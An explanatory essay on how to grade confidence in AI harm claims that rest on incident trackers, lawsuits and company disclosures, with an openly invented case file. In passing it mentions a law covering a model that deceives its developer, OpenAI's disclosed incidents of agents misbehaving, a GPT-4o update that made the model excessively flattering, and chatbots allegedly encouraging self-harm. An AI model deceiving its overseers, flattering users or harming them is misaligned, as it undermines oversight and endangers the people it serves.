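# Rating confidence in AI harms when the evidence is reports and allegations, not formal findings

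## What a confidence rating is for, and what reports of AI harm look like

A confidence rating is a short label, such as "low" or "high", that shows how well the evidence supports a judgement. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and emergency planners routinely attach such labels to their conclusions. This is harder for people who record harm from artificial intelligence (AI), because most of what the public knows about such harm comes from news stories, complaints and lawsuits. This evidence is anecdotal, which means it consists of reports of individual cases that no formal procedure or controlled study has tested. Adjudicated findings, which a court, regulator or official investigator reaches after a formal procedure, are much scarcer.

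### Incident trackers and risk registers

An incident tracker is a database of events in which an AI system allegedly caused, or nearly caused, harm. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020; contributors submit articles and editors review them. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, started its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in 2023 and uses language models to sort clusters of news coverage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor 9,218. The two collections overlap. In September, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined them with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. After merging duplicates and removing monitor entries that involved no actual harm, they had 9,001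 distinct incidents since 2016, fewer than the monitor alone had listed some months earlier.

An incident is a specific event of alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system allegedly played a part. A report is a single document about an event, such as an article, complaint, court filing or post, and one incident may have many reports. By 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, most of them from the popular press, sorted into just over 300 incidents (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*).

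Organisations define "incident" differently. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD definition, under which an incident must have led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that laws differ too. The EU's AI Act requires actual harm for a "serious incident", whereas California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

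Outside the OECD's scheme, "hazard" usually has a broader meaning: a source of possible harm, whether or not harm has yet occurred. A risk register lists hazards in this broader sense and rates each for likelihood, severity and sometimes confidence. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *Risk Register*, defines a risk register more loosely as a central record of an organisation's current risks. A well-known example is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary organisations. It covers 95 risks and scores sudden emergencies, but the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) places AI among the "chronic" risks, which officials assess by a separate method.

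Trackers record past events, and their data feeds the registers that look ahead to future risks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists preventing repeat failures, discovering new risks and pricing insurance among the uses of incident data. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 AI risk and safety professionals from banks, consultancies, governments, charities and universities in early 2026, and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are increasing. Compliance teams in finance were making do with news links that colleagues shared. In a companion survey, 42 of 44 respondents said they would use a dashboard of results if they could trust it. Their trust depended partly on open acknowledgement of reporting bias and gaps in the data, which is close to a request for confidence ratings.

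### Why the evidence is mostly anecdotal

Few laws compel anyone to report AI harm. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted only four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI: China, the EU, California and South Korea. New York's mandate takes effect in 2027. Under the European and Californian rules, reports go to authorities who are not required to publish them, so these rules add little to a public tracker.

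Most of the remaining evidence is journalism. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to company filings, the companies that provided or deployed the systems reported fewer than 2% themselves. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of them, mostly news articles they had happened to read. On its page *AI Incidents*, the OECD calls press coverage a starting point because many incidents never become public.

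Second-hand reports of AI harm can lack both the affected person's own account and the technical record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children, all reported by journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, never by the children themselves. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases mostly hold high-level descriptions. When developers keep their incident records internal, outsiders cannot work out what went wrong.

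The recorded cases are also not a fair sample. Before an event enters a tracker, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise AI as a factor, write it down and tell someone who publishes it. Whoever runs the tracker then has to find the published report and judge it to be in scope. Mengesha and colleagues contrast two cases. In one, a chatbot in the United States produces a shocking reply that spreads on social media, and the company issues a public statement. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English penalises the residents of certain postcodes for years until the lender replaces it. The chatbot case will almost certainly appear in a tracker and the credit-scoring case probably never will, although it may well have hurt more people.

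### Severity, likelihood and confidence

Severity is how bad the harm is if it occurs. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) scores deaths from 1 to 5 in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). An emergency that kills up to 40 people scores 1, and one that kills more than 5,000 scores 5.

Likelihood is the probability that a claim is true or an event will occur. The National Risk Register puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic within five years at between 5% and 25%.

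Confidence is how well the evidence supports a judgement, which is different from the probability that the judgement assigns. In a worked example, UKHSA scores a risk at 3 for likelihood with high confidence and at 2 for impact with moderate confidence. It draws an arrow from the impact score across the boundary of the neighbouring score to show that the impact score could be wrong by one step. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition of the national register, bases confidence on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside factors that might undermine it.

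Severity, likelihood and confidence can vary independently. An analyst may be highly confident that an event is improbable, or may have to guess at the odds of a disaster. A separate confidence score helps people decide what to do. Suppose two hazards have the same severity and likelihood, but one estimate rests on decades of records and the other on a few newspaper articles. Spending on prevention is easier to justify for the first, while the sensible next step for the second may be to find out more. A separate score also makes it harder to mistake the severity of an allegation for evidence that it is true. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, gives each incident 30 severity ratings from 0 to 5 and records confidence in another column, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026).

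### Occurrence, causation and frequency

A confidence rating applies to a particular claim, and a report of AI harm may support any of three: that an event happened (occurrence), that the AI system helped cause it (causation), or that such events are common or rising (frequency).

A single source can be strong evidence on one of these and nearly worthless on another. Suppose a newspaper publishes a hospital record and the chat logs of a patient who confided in a chatbot before self-harming. If the documents are genuine, occurrence is hardly in doubt. Causation is much less certain, since people often turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, and the logs cannot show what would have happened without it. The story is almost no evidence of frequency, because newspapers choose striking cases.

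By contrast, a usage statistic can help show how often something happens, but it doesn't identify a particular event. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure doesn't show whether any reply made anyone's condition better or worse.

Mengesha and colleagues encountered the difference when they tried to measure this harm. They searched for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users. The AI Incident Database yielded two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite narratives, which are reports that describe a general pattern or many cases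 rather than one event. Matches in the OECD monitor rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed composite narratives and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The trackers could support the claim that the harm occurred in a handful of cases, but almost no claim about how often it occurred.

To estimate frequency, the researchers needed a measure of exposure, the amount of use or contact that gives a harm the chance to occur. They combined OpenAI's 0.15% with estimates of chatbot use and the company's own test results on how well its models respond. Relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those with an inadequate response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with an inadequate response therefore fell from 60% to about a third. The researchers gave this result medium confidence, which seems generous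 because both series apply one company's percentages to every other chatbot, and their own simulation gave only a 58.6% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. They also counted inadequate responses rather than injuries, so even a perfect count would not show whether chatbots caused injuries.

Raw totals from a tracker therefore depend on how readily people report, how much people use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) warn that incident data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than occurrence. Even the number of reports attached to one incident is a poor guide to public interest in it. One prolific contributor told them of stopping the search for more articles when new ones added nothing or when time ran out. Trackers also tend to miss slow harms such as emotional dependency, which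 *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* lists among the harms that rarely produce a reportable event.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory offers a way to state how far one piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then reads:

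new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst gives a claim odds of 1 to 9 before reading a news story, and judges that such a story would be three times more likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. The new odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The story supports the claim, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio depends on the claim as much as on the evidence, so the same news story may have a high ratio for occurrence, a modest one for causation and one close to 1 for frequency. The 25% is a likelihood, not a measure of confidence, because an analyst who guessed both inputs could get the same number as one who spent a month checking them.

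### An invented case file

The register entry below and its evidence are invented, so that different ways of grading can be tested on the same example. The entry reads "conversational AI systems contribute to self-harm".

| Evidence in the invented file | Amount |
|---|---|
| Press stories | 12, about 5 distinct events |
| Lawsuits | 3, over those same events; one settled without admission |
| Usage statistics | 1, from a provider |
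| Court verdicts | None |
| Controlled studies | None |

The file contains sixteen documents, but they describe only five events. The words "contribute to" make the entry a claim about causation, which assumes that the harm occurred and does not cover how often it occurs.

There are five views on how to treat such a file. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) represents the view that a tracker should record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true, and so without rating them. A stricter view, rooted in law, reserves high confidence for claims that a court, regulator or official investigator has upheld. Climate assessors rate the evidence and the agreement among experts separately, then base their confidence on both. Drug-safety monitors treat a group of reports as a signal, meaning information that suggests a possible new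 causal link and deserves investigation. Intelligence analysts separately grade the reliability of the source, the credibility of the claim and their confidence in the final judgement.

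## The view that trackers should record allegations without rating them

Atherton and McGregor's editorial guide for the AI Incident Database (version 2, 1 October 2026) states as its governing principle that the database records publicly documented allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". That judgment is left to users, and entries have no score for the strength of the evidence.

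### The case for leaving allegations unrated

The case for recording allegations without rating them rests largely on what editors cannot find out. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unavailable facts from unattainable ones. An unavailable fact, such as which version of a model was running, may exist in a developer's records that the editor cannot see. An unattainable fact is one that nobody can recover, perhaps because somebody destroyed the logs or the system never kept any. Causation can be unattainable too, since it depends on what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. A law that forced companies to report would supply some of the unavailable facts but none of the unattainable ones. An editor who rated an allegation without these facts would often be guessing, and the rating would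 make the guess look more authoritative than it was.

Paeth and colleagues add that similar uncertainty never stopped aviation or cybersecurity from collecting incident reports. The database is modelled partly on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives each reported software flaw a single identifier that everyone can use to refer to it, as incident numbers do for incidents. An insurer, a journalist and a researcher who look up the same incident may need different standards of proof, and may care about different claims, whether about what happened, what caused it or how often it happens. No single grade would suit them all, but each can read the attached reports and judge. The guide therefore treats copying a source into the database as preservation, and says editors must not paraphrase or improve the text.

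A tracker that waited for proof would also be nearly empty, because so few AI harms ever reach a court or regulator.

### How an allegation gets in

Recording allegations does not mean accepting all of them. Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, and not just a general risk or trend?
2. Does the source establish that an AI system was involved, even if nobody knows which one?
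3. Did the AI system help to produce the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential event, and can the editor express any uncertainty without speculating?

For the third question, editors use a "but-for" test like the one used in law, asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission. The AI need not be the only cause or the main one. If ordinary weak access controls expose employee data that a company collected for an AI project, the event fails the test because no AI caused the leak. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on usually fails too, because it caused no harm. A voice-cloning scam passes even if a bank employee stops the transfer, since only outside intervention prevented the loss.

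Taken literally, the but-for test requires editors to decide causation, which is the kind of fact that Paeth and colleagues say may be unattainable. The test fits the governing principle only if editors assume the report is accurate and then judge whether the AI made a difference. An entry in the database therefore means that a source gives AI a causal role in some harm, not that an editor has confirmed that role. According to the guide, "implicated" implies neither a proven defect nor unlawful conduct.

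Editors also choose a "baseline report", the source they build the entry on. Atherton and McGregor prefer primary public documents, such as regulators' notices, court filings, recall reports and company disclosures. They rank independent reports with clear sourcing next, followed by specialised or local outlets with unique facts. A first-hand social media post is acceptable when it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. Between sources of similar quality, editors choose the earliest one outside a paywall.

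This order mostly ranks documents by how precisely they specify an event, though it resembles a ranking of reliability. The top tier includes both a regulator's investigation and a plaintiff's complaint, which is one side's account. Atherton and McGregor recognize the general problem, noting that a primary source can be authoritative about what an institution did while protecting it from blame.

### Wording as an informal grade

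The rules for titles come closest to a rating. The table arranges them roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| State of the evidence | Wording in the title |
|---|---|
| Dispute over whether material is authentic or AI-generated | Attribute the judgement, as in "Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated" |
| Allegation in a source or pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
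| Settlement without admission | Keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged |
| Admission by a company or institution | State the admitted event directly; stay cautious about disputed causation or harm |
| Formal finding by a court or regulator | State the finding directly and name the body where useful |

Wording such as "purportedly" grades the evidence for a claim. A settlement doesn't change the wording, while an admission strengthens it only for the admitted event. Wording can also grade parts of a claim separately, which a single label cannot do. For example, one title states as fact that investment advertisements defrauded 5,000 Swedes of 500 million kronor, and applies "purportedly" only to the use of AI to make them.

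In practice, the wording does little to separate strong entries from weak ones, because almost every entry has it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 108 incidents that the database added between November 2025 and January 2026. Some form of "reported", "alleged" or "purported" appears in 107 of the titles. The exception concerns deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) in the 2020 Delhi election. One title says ChatGPT was "Reportedly Found" to reproduce protected German lyrics in a copyright case, which hedges what sounds like a court's conclusion. Version 2 is newer than these titles, and under it editors should state formal findings directly, so later entries may vary more. It still doesn't rank "allegedly", "reportedly" and "purportedly" against one another.

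### Graders built on top of the database

Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the core editing method does not explicitly deal with uncertainty. They leave that to users and to classification schemes that others apply to the entries. One such scheme, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, records what an AI system was for, how it worked and which technical fault explains the harm. Annotators mark each answer as "known" or "potential", save the passage they relied on and write down their reasoning. Later editors can change a "potential" cause to "known" if better evidence arrives.

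These labels grade the technical explanation and assume that the event took place. By 2024, annotators had applied the taxonomy to only 188 of more than 750 incidents. The taxonomy fits deliberate misuse badly, because a deepfake tool used for fraud may be working exactly as its makers intended. This gap is large, since malicious actors account for 567 of the 1,498 incidents in the data behind *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*.

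The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to cover the whole database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes two steps. The model first reads the reports on an incident, summarises them, lists the harms and assigns risk categories. In a separate request, it rates the severity of each harm using only that structured list. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original articles had contributed to wrong classifications. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision so people can trace its mistakes.

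Spot checks in April 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by 1 or 2 points. Differences were more common for qualitative harms, such as damage to civil rights, than for countable ones. A few incidents had much wider gaps, and Mylius attributed some of these to thin or inconsistent reports.

A newer check shows that people disagree as well. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then discussed them and settled on final labels, which the researchers compared with the labels from eight models. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with a heavier penalty for large disagreements. Before their discussion, the two reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, which is usually called "fair". Several models equalled or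 beat that figure, but it is low. The comparison also favours the models somewhat, since a label agreed through discussion is probably less erratic than either person's first answer. Mengesha and colleagues tested their own language-model pipeline against human raters and call this a "sanity-check", because they had only three to six pairs of human raters per topic.

None of this tests whether the reports are true. MIT told its reviewers to use only the reports, so a reviewer and a model could agree perfectly about an event that never happened. The tracker's "confidence" rating has the same limit, because it reflects whether the reports contained enough information for a reliable classification. A detailed but false complaint could therefore get a higher rating than a true two-sentence news item. A register that copied this rating into its own confidence column would be confusing confidence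 in the classification with confidence that the event happened.

The severity scores cause a similar problem when researchers use them outside the tracker. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* uses 44,940 of them as its observations of harm, so an unproven allegation with a severity of 4 counts the same as a proven harm with a severity of 4.

### Other trackers

The OECD monitor doesn't grade evidence either. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD says it does not independently verify the news articles it collects. Language models label each article as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, and the monitor gives the event the most common label. This determines which definition the event fits, not whether the reports are true, so five newspapers that repeat one mistaken story would produce a unanimous result. A model also rates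 severity, using three articles from outlets that rank highly in their countries. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would at least make it possible to tell allegations from findings.

Each entry's label comes with an explanation, which is also about the definition. In July, the OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) combined American losses of $893 million, British losses of £1.28 billion and gambling fraud in Africa in one entry. According to the machine-written explanation, the label applies because criminals used AI to cause financial harm. The explanation does not address how well established the figures were, or AI's part in them.

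The AIAAIC Repository also appears to have no evidence grade. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared AIAAIC's data fields with those of the AI Incident Database as of May 2024. AIAAIC had fields for the media trigger, the issues and several kinds of harm, but neither database had a field for evidence or confidence. Combining the trackers does not supply a grade. When Allmendinger and colleagues pooled all three, their language model kept any record that reported that harm had occurred, however weak the support.

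### When readers take entries as findings

The main objection to this approach is that readers treat a database entry as a finding, whatever the guide tells them. For example, on 2 February 2026, Atherton published the list of 108 incidents on the database's blog, with a commentary that included the heading "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that within four days the Guardian had reported what they call an informal blog post as a study, under the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

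Other outlets repeated the description or added to it. TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) also credited "a study by the AI Incident Database". PaymentsJournal wrote that the database had documented more than a hundred deepfake incidents in the three months. But the 108 entries included Waymo collisions, made-up citations in textbooks and a prank on a Taco Bell drive-through.

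The database's maintainers reply that they tell people how to read its records. Atherton and McGregor describe an incident title as a summary of claims from sources, "not a finding of legal liability or technical causation". They ask researchers to read the attached reports and not to present incident counts as safety rates without measuring exposure and accounting for bias in coverage. Atherton's next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), in May, mentioned the Guardian article and reminded readers that the entries are a snapshot of what has been reported.

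This answers the objection only in part. Researchers who look for the guide's cautions will find them, but most people who read a headline will not look. The February heading was also the database's own, and it lacked the hedging that the editors put into incident titles. It made a claim about frequency, for which press reports are poor evidence. Hedges also get lost downstream. For example, MIT's site omits the word "allegedly" from its ready-made search for "Malicious-actor incidents causing severe or catastrophic harm".

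Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor and Mylius, go further than the guide. They regard the episode as a sign that the public wants overall judgements and that whoever makes them has a duty to get them right. They also tested whether the database's counts could support such judgements. California provides a rare official count for comparison, because it requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database's monthly total of self-driving incidents had a correlation of only 0.123 with the official one, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they used each series to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the results matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

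They propose a panel of experts who would combine incident data with knowledge of how widely people use a technology, and then declare which phase a harm has reached, much as health agencies do for epidemics. To test the idea, they read the self-driving reports themselves and identified the arrival and departure of Cruise, a major operator, as turning points. The test is weak because they already had the official data. Their proposal still requires somebody to rate the evidence, even if the archive's editors do not.

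A smaller change that would help with individual entries is to add a field recording whether each one describes an allegation, an admission, a settlement or a formal finding. Editors already decide this when they word a title. The field would let users filter entries by category without requiring editors to rule on whether any allegation is true.

### The case file under this view

The invented register entry, "conversational AI systems contribute to self-harm", would not qualify as an incident, because it describes a general pattern. Each of the five events behind it could have its own entry, as long as the chatbot reportedly played a causal role. The three lawsuits would go in the entries for the events they concern. The provider's usage statistic doesn't identify a specific event, so it could at most support an "issue", the database's term for a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected.

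Editors would describe the chatbot's role as alleged in all five titles, including the one for the event whose lawsuit ended in a settlement without admission. The database already has titles like "ChatGPT Allegedly Encouraged 23-Year-Old Texas User's Suicide During Extended Conversations". The register entry would get no confidence rating, and its owner would still have to decide how far the five records of alleged harm, with their attached sources, support a causal claim.

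The add-on grading systems would not establish whether the chatbots contributed to the harm. Under the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, annotators would probably mark any technical cause as "potential", since the file contains no investigation of the systems. The five incidents might score high on severity in the MIT tracker, and high on confidence too if the complaints quote long passages of chat. Those scores would show only that the allegations are serious and detailed.

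## The view that only formal findings deserve high confidence

The owner of a risk register could borrow a rule from the law and keep confidence in a claim below "high" until a court, regulator or official investigator has upheld it. Under this rule, the owner can still give allegations a "low" or "moderate" rating while a case is pending.

### The case for waiting

Formal procedures produce evidence that journalists and tracker editors cannot get. Authorities can order companies to hand over records. Several US states did this when they subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety, Fortune (2026) reported in June. In a lawsuit, each side can also demand documents from the other.

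*Benavides v. Tesla* shows that a lawsuit can uncover evidence that reporters could not have gathered at the scene. In April 2019, a Tesla running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The Tesla had stored a record of what its cameras detected, but for years the company said it did not have the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working with the plaintiffs found the record in a copy of the car's computer, and that Tesla later told the court its own servers had held the data all along. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead.

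Courts also test what people tell them. Witnesses testify under oath, can be prosecuted for lying, and answer questions from the other side's lawyers. A Tesla technician attested that he had never switched on the unit that held the record, and Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence that contradicted it. Jurors also heard both sides interpret the recovered data. The plaintiffs argued that the car failed to warn its driver, while Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to stop.

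A third advantage is a stated standard of proof. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia said the claimant had to show that the claim was "more likely than not" true. Readers can look up what that standard means, but analysts may use ratings such as "moderate" and "high" differently.

The last argument is about fairness, since a public rating that blames a company's product for a death can do damage before the company has answered. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, the parents of a 16-year-old sued in August 2025 and OpenAI filed its answer in late November, so anyone who rated the claim in September would have heard only the parents' side.

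### What each legal stage establishes

The argument for waiting applies to findings, but most of what happens in a lawsuit is not a finding. The table describes what is usual in American civil cases, though details vary between courts.

| Stage | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Somebody has formally made specific allegations | Whether any of them is true |
| Ruling on a motion to dismiss | The allegations, if true, could make the defendant liable | Whether they are true |
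| Summary judgment | Whether the evidence leaves a real factual dispute for trial | Which side is right, if a trial follows |
| Settlement | Both sides prefer agreed terms to a trial | Everything in dispute, unless somebody admits it |
| Consent order | A company accepts duties that an authority can enforce | Often the alleged conduct, since many orders contain no admission |
| Regulator's finding | An official body has reached a conclusion under its own rules | Whether it survives a challenge in court |
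| Jury verdict | The plaintiff has or has not proved a legal claim in this case | Other cases, and any appeal |
| Appeal | Whether the lower court made a serious legal error | Often the facts, on which appeal judges usually defer to the jury |

Rulings on motions to dismiss are easy to misread because they can present allegations as if they were established facts. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that she was taking the mother's allegations as true for this ruling, then spent several pages describing the boy's conversations and decline. Her account dates his death to February 2025, four months after the lawsuit began. A tracker that copied the account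 as a judicial finding would repeat this error and present the allegations as proven. The judge let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), but this meant only that they were legally plausible.

In January 2026, the defendants agreed "in principle" to settle, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The settlements covered Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, and Duffy could not immediately obtain the terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court had made no finding on whether a chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

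There is no finding on causation in *Raine* either. The parents allege that ChatGPT became their son Adam's "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still make matters worse. The transcripts could help settle this. OpenAI had filed them under seal, but stated in December that the family wanted only a portion to stay secret (OpenAI, 2025). In February a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI in California and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California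 state court* (2026).

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, following the Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), filed in June. A complaint is one side's case, not a regulator's conclusion, even when a public official files it. The eight states also offer less independent support than their number suggests, because they coordinated, shared lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and their examples of harm include suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice. Even a complete victory might therefore establish that OpenAI misled parents, but not that ChatGPT injured a particular child.

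*Moffatt* did end in a finding. In 2024, the law firm Dentons reports, the tribunal decided that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 to a man who had relied on the chatbot's advice about bereavement fares. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, points out that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all, though people often cite it as an AI case. A register could therefore give a high confidence rating to the claim that the chatbot misinformed a customer, and a much lower one to the claim that an AI system did.

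*Benavides* went furthest. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and the driver, who had bent down to look for his phone, 67% responsible, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The award against Tesla was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber is a business group that filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The verdict stands for now, but a register should record that a higher court may still reverse it.

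### Why one verdict doesn't cover a class of systems

"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, so a court can meet that standard and still be wrong quite often. If the evidence in each of ten lawsuits makes the claim 60% probable, a court that applies the standard correctly will find for the plaintiff all ten times, and about four of those findings will be false. Because the standard sets only a minimum likelihood, any high confidence has to come from the quality of the evidence and of the procedure that tested it.

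Other standards are stricter. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Florida requires "clear and convincing" evidence before a jury may award punitive damages. The *Benavides* jury therefore had to apply a stricter standard to Tesla's conduct before awarding $200 million in punitive damages, but it needed only the ordinary standard to decide whether Autopilot helped cause the crash.

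A verdict also concerns particular people, a particular product and the evidence that two sets of lawyers chose to present. The *Benavides* jury considered a 2019 Model S on one Florida road. The plaintiffs' two main theories of defective design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and that it did too little to keep them attentive, according to Marquette University Law School. These criticisms could apply to many cars. But Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla had already won two lawsuits over alleged design flaws, and the new verdict doesn't overturn those results.

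A sound finding about one case supports a modest general claim. If a chatbot contributed to one person's self-harm, chatbots can contribute to self-harm. The case doesn't show that most chatbots do, that newer versions still do, or that such cases are common. A regulator who examines many cases together can better answer those questions, as US regulators could when they ordered investigations and recalls of Teslas after dozens of serious crashes.

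Legal responsibility can also differ from causation. The *Benavides* plaintiffs were bystanders. In most states, as Marquette University Law School explains, a driver who sued after being two-thirds at fault would have collected nothing. A register that counted only successful claims would then have missed the car's contribution to the crash, even if that contribution was the same.

### What companies disclose about themselves

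A company's admission of its own failure belongs in a separate class. No court has tested it, but the company has access to the records and would rarely publish such an embarrassing account if nothing had happened. The admission therefore has a high likelihood ratio as evidence that the failure occurred.

OpenAI has disclosed a series of incidents in which its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, misbehaved. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, a Fortune article from October 2026, put the total at 19. The state attorneys general cite OpenAI's admissions about one incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Iowa adds a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. There is better evidence that the events in these parts of the complaints occurred than there is for allegations that rest only on a plaintiff's account,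 but the legal claims based on those events remain unproven.

Admissions are weaker evidence of causation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes an update in April 2025 that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI admitted the problem but could say only that several changes together "may have played a part". Disclosures are also poor evidence of frequency, since the company decides which incidents to look for and which to publish. A rise in disclosures might mean worse behaviour, better monitoring or greater candour.

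A company's statements in its own defence need a separate grade. OpenAI, which claims that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, has the fullest records but is also the party being sued. A register should treat the claim as checkable but unconfirmed until someone independent has read the transcripts.

### Delay, settlement and selection

A product can be obsolete by the time a formal finding about it arrives. The *Benavides* verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal was still pending after seven. On that timetable, a finding about a chatbot would probably concern a model that its maker had long since replaced. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI policy should count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm, because the science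 is too immature to supply the controlled trials that medicine relies on.

Many strong cases will never reach a verdict. Tesla settled at least four similar lawsuits before trial. Angulo and the dead woman's sister told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down "a lot of money" in a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Had they accepted, there would have been no verdict, and much of the evidence might have stayed private. Defendants have the most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the cases that reach a verdict may understate the harm. But defendants also settle weak cases to avoid costs and publicity, so a settlement is weak evidence for or against an allegation.

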